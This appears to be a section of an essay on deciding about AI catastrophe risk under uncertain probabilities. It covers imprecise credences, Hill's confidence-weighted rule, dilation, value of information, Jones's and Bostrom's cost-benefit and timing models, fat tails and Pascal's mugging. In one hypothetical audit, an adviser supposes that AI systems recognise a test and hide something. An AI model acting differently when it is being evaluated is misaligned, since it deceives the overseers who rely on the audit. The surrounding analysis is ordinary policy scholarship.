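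Defenders of permissive rules have other replies. Levi accepts that his theory can allow someone to reject both bets, but doesn't think this is irrational. Roberts argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (2013) that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness, like the unclear boundary of "tall". Sarah Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) that choices spread over time are evidence for imprecise credences, once people recognize how complicated their intuitions about rational choice are. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a poor decision rule wouldn't show that the underlying beliefs were wrong. Someone torn between two careers might also choose inconsistently over time, but few people would conclude from this that every pair of careers must have a precise ranking.

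Elga's argument seems a good reason to judge connected decisions together. Governments can do this without claiming to know a precise probability. The argument is weaker as an argument about what people should believe.

### Hill's rule for high stakes

The rules so far use the same range however high the stakes are. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that people should rely on a belief in a high-stakes decision only if they hold it with high confidence. Confidence here means how sure someone is of a probability, much as it does for Friedman and Zeckhauser. In Hill's example, two patients each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All of the first patient's tests support that figure, but the second patient's tests conflict. A doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient, though standard decision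 theory requires the same treatment for both.

Hill replaces the single range with a set of nested ranges. People are most confident that the probability lies in the widest range, because it excludes the least. The ranges in the table below are invented, and the last two columns show the result of applying the worst-case rule to each.

| Confidence | Range | Cost of $10 billion | Cost of $200 billion |
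|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.38% only | Act | Don't act |
| Medium | 0.2% to 1.5% | Act | Don't act |
| High | 0.01% to 3% | Act | Act |

In symbols, Hill's version of the worst-case rule gives an option f the score

min E_p(f), over every p in D(f)

where D(f) is the range that the decision maker considers suitable for the stakes. The proposal also works with other rules. One version chooses an option only if every probability in the suitable range supports it. It would agree with the first two rows of the table but give no answer in the third.

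The result at $200 billion therefore depends on how the stakes are measured. For simple bets, Hill uses the largest amount someone could win or lose. By that measure, a $100 trillion catastrophe puts both decisions near the top of the scale, and the government should use the widest range. The stakes could also be measured by how much the government's choice changes the expected cost, which is at most a few hundred billion dollars. Someone who used this second measure might settle for the medium range. The first measure seems too strict, because it would make even a small research grant a high-stakes decision.

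Hill's proposal also has experts supply the nested ranges and officials decide how much confidence a decision needs, which is a value judgment. An ordinary range combines what an analyst knows with how much confidence the analyst chose to require. If one analyst reports 0.01% to 3% and another reports 0.2% to 1.5%, the first may know less, or may simply be more cautious about what to rule out. Officials who applied the worst-case rule to the $200 billion precaution would act on the first report but not on the second, and might not realize that their decision depended on an analyst's caution.

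Climate scientists already report something like nested ranges. In the 2025 slides, Hill cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel calls 2.5 to 4°C "likely" with high confidence, and calls warming below 5°C "very likely" with only medium confidence. Nobody appears to have collected forecasts of AI catastrophe in this form, though doing so would require little more than asking forecasters which of their judgments they were most confident in.

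Hill shows that no set of bets acceptable under the rule guarantees a loss, even though the rule uses different probabilities at different stakes. This is possible because people can have different prices for buying and selling a bet. Suppose an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black and 20 white ones. Someone might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball is black, but refuse to sell the same bet for less than $800,000. At stakes of $1, they might accept a narrower gap. The larger danger is that an official who disliked the result could change the required level of confidence after seeing the forecasts.

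### Where the range ends

A decision based on a range still depends on arbitrary numbers. Evidence too poor to justify an estimate of exactly 0.38% probably can't justify a range that ends at exactly 3% either, and moving that endpoint can change the decision. At $200 billion, the worst-case rule stops favoring action if the top of the range falls from 3% to 1.9%, and the regret rule starts favoring action if it rises to 4%.

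The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires, just as someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the moon but someone predicting tides can't. Lyon (2017) combines two models of imprecise belief to represent vague credences, and presents evidence that this can make a group's combined forecasts more accurate. The encyclopedia describes Lyon's model as adding a best guess to the range, so a report might give a best guess of 0.38% with a range of 0.01% to 3%. Hill's nested ranges also help because different decisions can use different ranges, though each range still has its own endpoints.

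Officials can avoid part of the problem by asking about the break-even probability directly. For the $200 billion precaution, they need to know how good the best argument is for a probability above 2%, but not whether the range ends at 3% or 5%.

Ranges are also harder to check than single numbers. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities can be strictly proper, unlike the Brier and log scores for single numbers. A forecaster who says "0% to 100%" can never be wrong, and there is no perfect way to decide how much to penalize such an uninformative forecast.

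### When learning widens the range

New evidence can make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose two advisers both put the risk of the catastrophe at 1.5% but disagree about how to interpret an audit of AI systems. Both give a clean result a 50% chance. One would find a clean result reassuring and lower their estimate to 0.5%. The other would suspect that the systems had recognized the test and were hiding something, and would raise their estimate to 2.5%. A bad result would raise the first adviser's estimate to 2.5% and lower the second's to 0.5%. Whatever the audit finds, the range will widen from a single number to 0.5–2.5%.

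Under the worst-case rule, the government would reject the $200 billion precaution before the audit, because 1.5% is below the 2% break-even probability. After either result, it would evaluate both options using a probability of 2.5% and buy the precaution. Before the audit, it can foresee this purchase and expects it to waste $50 billion, because the precaution is worth only $150 billion at 1.5%. Under the rule, the government should therefore pay up to $50 billion to prevent a free audit. Elga makes this general criticism of the rule in the errata. The problem can't arise with precise credences, because free information then never makes the expected result of a decision worse, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967.

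Even with dilation, each adviser would respond sensibly to the audit, and the wider range only reveals a disagreement that their matching estimates had hidden. A government shouldn't pay to avoid learning about that disagreement. It could decide before the audit which results would justify the precaution, and keep to that decision. Better still, it could design the audit so that the advisers agree beforehand on what a clean result would mean.

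New evidence can also fail to narrow a range. If everyone agrees on what the evidence means, it multiplies the odds at both ends by the same amount. Suppose an incident occurs that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The bottom of the range rises from 0.01% to 0.1% and the top rises from 3% to about 24%, so the odds at the two ends still differ by a factor of about 300. A range from 0% to 100% would not change.

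Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, suggests that once the incident happens, people might have reason to discard any views on which it was very unlikely. Removing the probabilities based on those views could narrow the range considerably, though someone has to decide how unlikely the incident must have been on a view to justify discarding it.

### When to pay for information

A government that can't choose between the two options may be able to buy a study first. Valuing the study requires assigning probabilities to the possible risks, so suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 3%. The average risk is then about 1.5%, and without a study the government would not buy the $200 billion precaution. A perfect study would find a 3% risk half the time, and the government would then buy the precaution and gain $100 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $50 billion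 if it causes no delay. If it takes a year, and the precaution's benefits would have been spread evenly over 20 years, its value falls to $42.5 billion.

No study of AI catastrophe would be perfect. This one would be worth about $14 billion if it gave the right answer 80% of the time, but nothing if it were right only 70% of the time, because then even a finding of high risk would not raise the government's estimate enough to justify buying the precaution a year late. Evidence too weak to change a decision may be common, since even one of the best questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project would barely have brought the two sides closer.

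Delaying the $10 billion precaution is a mistake even if the study is free and perfectly accurate. The study could save the government at most $9 billion, by showing that the precaution was unnecessary. But if the risk is 3%, a year's delay would lose $15 billion of protection. On average, the government does $3 billion better by acting immediately.

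## Cost-benefit arguments about AI catastrophe

The $100 trillion catastrophe was a round number chosen for an example. To compare a real precaution with its cost, a government has to put a value on the deaths it might prevent. The usual method is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about that figure, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

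### What a probability is worth

For each person, a precaution is worth

$10 million × risk of death × share of the risk removed

The table gives the result for four levels of risk.

| Risk of death | All of it removed | A tenth removed | A thousandth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 0.38% | $38,000 | $3,800 | $38 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 | $1 |
| 1 in 15 million | 67 cents | 7 cents | Under a tenth of a cent |

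The value is proportional to the risk, so an error in the forecast changes the value by the same factor. The 1 in 15 million figure is the public's median estimate of extinction risk when a survey asked for odds. The same people had earlier answered 5%, which would give a value of $500,000.

The value of a precaution depends as much on the share of the risk it removes as on the probability of the catastrophe. If removing a thousandth of a 1% risk is worth $100, so is removing a tenth of a 0.01% risk of the same catastrophe. Forecasters have argued for years about the probability of AI catastrophe, but there are far fewer estimates of how much any particular measure would reduce it.

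The 0.38% row overstates the value of precautions in one respect. It uses the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, and many people alive today will have died of other causes before most of that risk arrives. The superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at only 0.03%, which gives $3,000. However, people can also die in a catastrophe that humanity survives. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which implies at least a 0.073% risk of death for the average person, worth $7,300.

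The method also works less well for large risks, because what people pay to avoid small ones can't be scaled up forever. Removing a 1% risk is worth more than annual US economic output per person, about $85,000.

### Jones on how much to spend

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He acknowledges that this may not have been the right amount. His model asks what share of income, s, people should spend to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. The best share satisfies

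s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Average US consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right side is 1.8%, or about $1,000 per person.

The full model specifies how the risk falls as spending x rises:

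δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and the risk arrives after ten years. Jones sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half the reducible risk. People in the model care only about their own lives.

The March 2025 version of the paper concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0% to 2% and the other assumptions over wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

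These results appear to contain a units error. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in decades, so it counts ten years of spending as one. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person at the consumption figure Jones uses. That spending reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life.

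When both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case yields about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4%, or if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 81% of the reducible risk. By a rough recalculation, some spending would be worthwhile in only one simulation in six. The abstract of the published chapter still gives Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases.

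AI safety spending may still be worthwhile after the correction, because the baseline assumption about its effectiveness is a pessimistic guess. It implies that spending 1% of a year's GDP would remove only 0.7% of the reducible risk. If a tenth of that money, $85 per person, would instead remove 1% of the total risk, the benefit at a risk of 1% would be $1,000 per person, 12 times the cost. At a risk of 0.01%, the benefit would be $10, less than the cost. The program would break even at a risk of 0.085%, which is below the superforecasters' median for 2100 but above their median for 2050.

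### The growth and medicine that delay gives up

Besides spending money, society could reduce the risk by slowing AI down, but that would postpone any gains AI brings in incomes and health. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who considers the case against regulating AI for existential risks "overwhelming" because regulation would hold back "extraordinary benefits". The article also points out that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work critics of such regulation often cite, supports a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can determine its probability.

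Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk the benefits could justify. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but also brings a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

v ≤ g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, about 6 in the United States today. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, the break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. At 2% a year, people should stop at once.

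If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people should start using AI, but how long they should continue depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already rich, which economists describe with a parameter γ. If γ is 1, they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

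Another version has a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. They should accept it if it is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Jones assumes AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year and might also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table shows the largest acceptable risk of extinction.

| Value of γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
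|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% is acceptable in every case. The AI experts' 3% is too high only if γ is 3 and AI brings no medical gains. The concerned group in the 2023 project gave 20%, which is acceptable in all three cases with medical gains. So whether AI would help people live longer can matter more than which group's forecast is right.

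Medical gains have such a large effect because, like avoiding extinction, they save lives. When γ is 2 or more, extra income can't compensate for much risk because there is a limit to how much well-being money can buy. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% if γ is 2, or 2.6% if it is 3. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise finds that a society with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI if it couldn't eliminate the risk.

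Jones compares using AI now with never using it. He notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds the option of waiting. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

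(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below 97.1%. If AI would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33.3%.

These limits apply only when the alternative is never to launch. When safety research can lower the risk, waiting a year makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom's assumptions imply that people should launch once the risk falls below

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k + r)

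where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, k is the rate at which research lowers the risk, and r is the rate at which people discount the future.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch below, no discounting | Launch below, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

On these figures, waiting makes sense for risks below 10% only if safety research is progressing very fast. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% should both want to launch immediately.

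But the model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. To get an average of 40 more years of life from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets that rate at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. He also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of a population of 8 billion. With that death rate and no discounting, the launch point falls from 19% to about 6% for a 10% yearly cut in risk, and from 3.4% to 1% for a 50% cut. At these lower launch points, a forecast of 3% or 10% could be a reason to wait, but one of 0.38% still would not. The launch points would rise again as today's population ages.

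In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause for months or a few years while researchers test the finished system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving research to the military or to less cooperative countries. He also says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

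In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations. He seems right about consent, because no one is entitled to take a gamble for other people just because it would benefit them on average. Elderly and sick people also have much more to gain from an early launch than young, healthy people.

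### Fat tails

All of these calculations use a single probability for a single disaster. In work on climate change published in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman instead considered a range of possible losses. He was concerned with fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing at least $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing at least $10 trillion, a 0.01% chance of losing at least $100 trillion, and so on. Each tenfold range of losses then adds about $23 billion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite if losses have no upper limit. If the probability instead fell by a factor of 100 at each step, the expected loss would be $20 billion, and 90% of it would come from losses below $10 trillion.

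Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when data are scarce, because people don't know how widely outcomes vary and have to allow for a very wide range. If ruin is also infinitely bad, society should be willing to give up almost everything to make it slightly less likely. He called this the dismal theorem.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on treating ruin as infinitely bad, which people don't do in practice. If the loss has a limit, the expected loss is finite. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives a limit of $80,000 trillion, and the expected loss in the fat-tailed example is then about $120 billion. An analyst who studied only the more likely losses would still miss most of that amount, because it comes from the tail.

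### Pascal's mugging and cutoffs

If future people count too, the limit on losses can be so high that it hardly constrains the calculation. Philosophers illustrate the difficulty with Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. You put the chance of this at one in a quadrillion, so the stranger raises the offer to two quadrillion times the wallet's value. Someone who always maximizes expected value, and sees no limit to how good a reward can be, has to hand over the wallet.

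One response is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, because such men ignore that risk. This cutoff would turn the superforecasters' 0.0001% forecast for extinction by 2030 into zero, but not their 0.38% forecast for 2100. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a far lower cutoff, about 1 in 2 quadrillion for his own decisions, which would not affect any serious forecast of AI catastrophe.

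Whether a risk falls below a cutoff also depends on how people divide it up. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, so a government that applied Buffon's cutoff one year at a time would ignore the risk every year until 2100. The government would also ignore the risk if it applied the cutoff separately to enough different scenarios. It could instead add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one before applying the cutoff, but it would still have to choose a period.

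Applying the cutoff to the effect of each precaution creates a similar problem. If 10,000 measures would each lower a 1% risk by one in a million, a government could reject each one as negligible, even though together they would eliminate the risk. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities can also be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. She also argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't by itself defeat the case for prioritizing the far future.

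The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of weighing tiny chances of huge rewards has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose someone is certain to get one more year of happy life. They can trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then trade that for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999, so each looks like a good deal. After 10,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000.

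A theory is reckless if it implies that every trade of slightly more risk for a vastly greater reward is worth making, because together those trades give up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. If it implies that even one of them isn't worth making, it is timid. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Jones's models with γ of 2 or more are on the timid side, since in them even infinite consumption isn't worth a 10% risk of extinction.

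Timidity seems the more reasonable fault for a government, because a reckless rule would let anyone direct its budget if they claimed the stakes were high enough. But a government can deal with a 1% risk without settling the question.

### Is AI catastrophe a Pascal's wager?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case for acting on AI extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely God is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any precaution, whether it is 10% or one in a trillion. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the same reasoning would apply to an alien invasion, which governments mostly ignore.

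The usual reply to comparisons with Pascal's wager is that the probability of AI catastrophe isn't tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that Pascalian worries don't apply to risks of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and probably not to risks a few orders of magnitude smaller. It suggests that a risk of one in 10 billion would be small enough to raise them. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people's reasoning tends to break down at probabilities of around one in a billion, and suggests that they can reason about probabilities of 1 in 10,000 with practice.

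Governments already act on risks much smaller than 1%. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. That is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, and governments spend heavily on road safety. The 1% figure relies on Toby Ord's estimates, including a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century. By the same method, the chance of dying in an AI disaster alone is about 0.6%.

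This reply answers the complaint that the probability is too small, but not the complaint that no good evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority if the number were reliable. AI also differs from road safety in that a program that prevents one car death in a thousand will almost certainly save some lives every year, while one that removes a thousandth of a 1% extinction risk has a 99.999% chance of making no difference. The expected number of lives saved can still be large, but voters will probably never see the result.

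### Present lives and future ones

Shulman and Thornley, Bostrom's timing models, and Jones's baseline spending estimate all count only people alive today. These arguments don't depend on astronomical stakes, and they stop justifying a precaution once the probability of catastrophe is low enough. If 8 billion lives are valued at just $1 million each, a $10 billion measure that cuts the risk by a tenth breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

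Counting even one future generation can change the result. If Jones's model includes one the size of today's population, the value of survival triples, and optimal spending in the corrected baseline rises from zero to about 2.7% of GDP a year.

Other arguments depend on counting a very large number of future lives. Haggstrom quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. This figure assumes at least 10 million billion future lives. If only the 8 billion people alive now are counted, the same cut would save 80 lives on average.

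Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on estimates that count the value of future generations existing, because these would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and most people don't care that much whether future generations exist. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead governments to adopt almost as much protection as those estimates would.

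Giving weight to a vast future doesn't always justify more caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the largest acceptable risk for an AI that makes consumption infinite falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, since superintelligent AI might protect it from other dangers.
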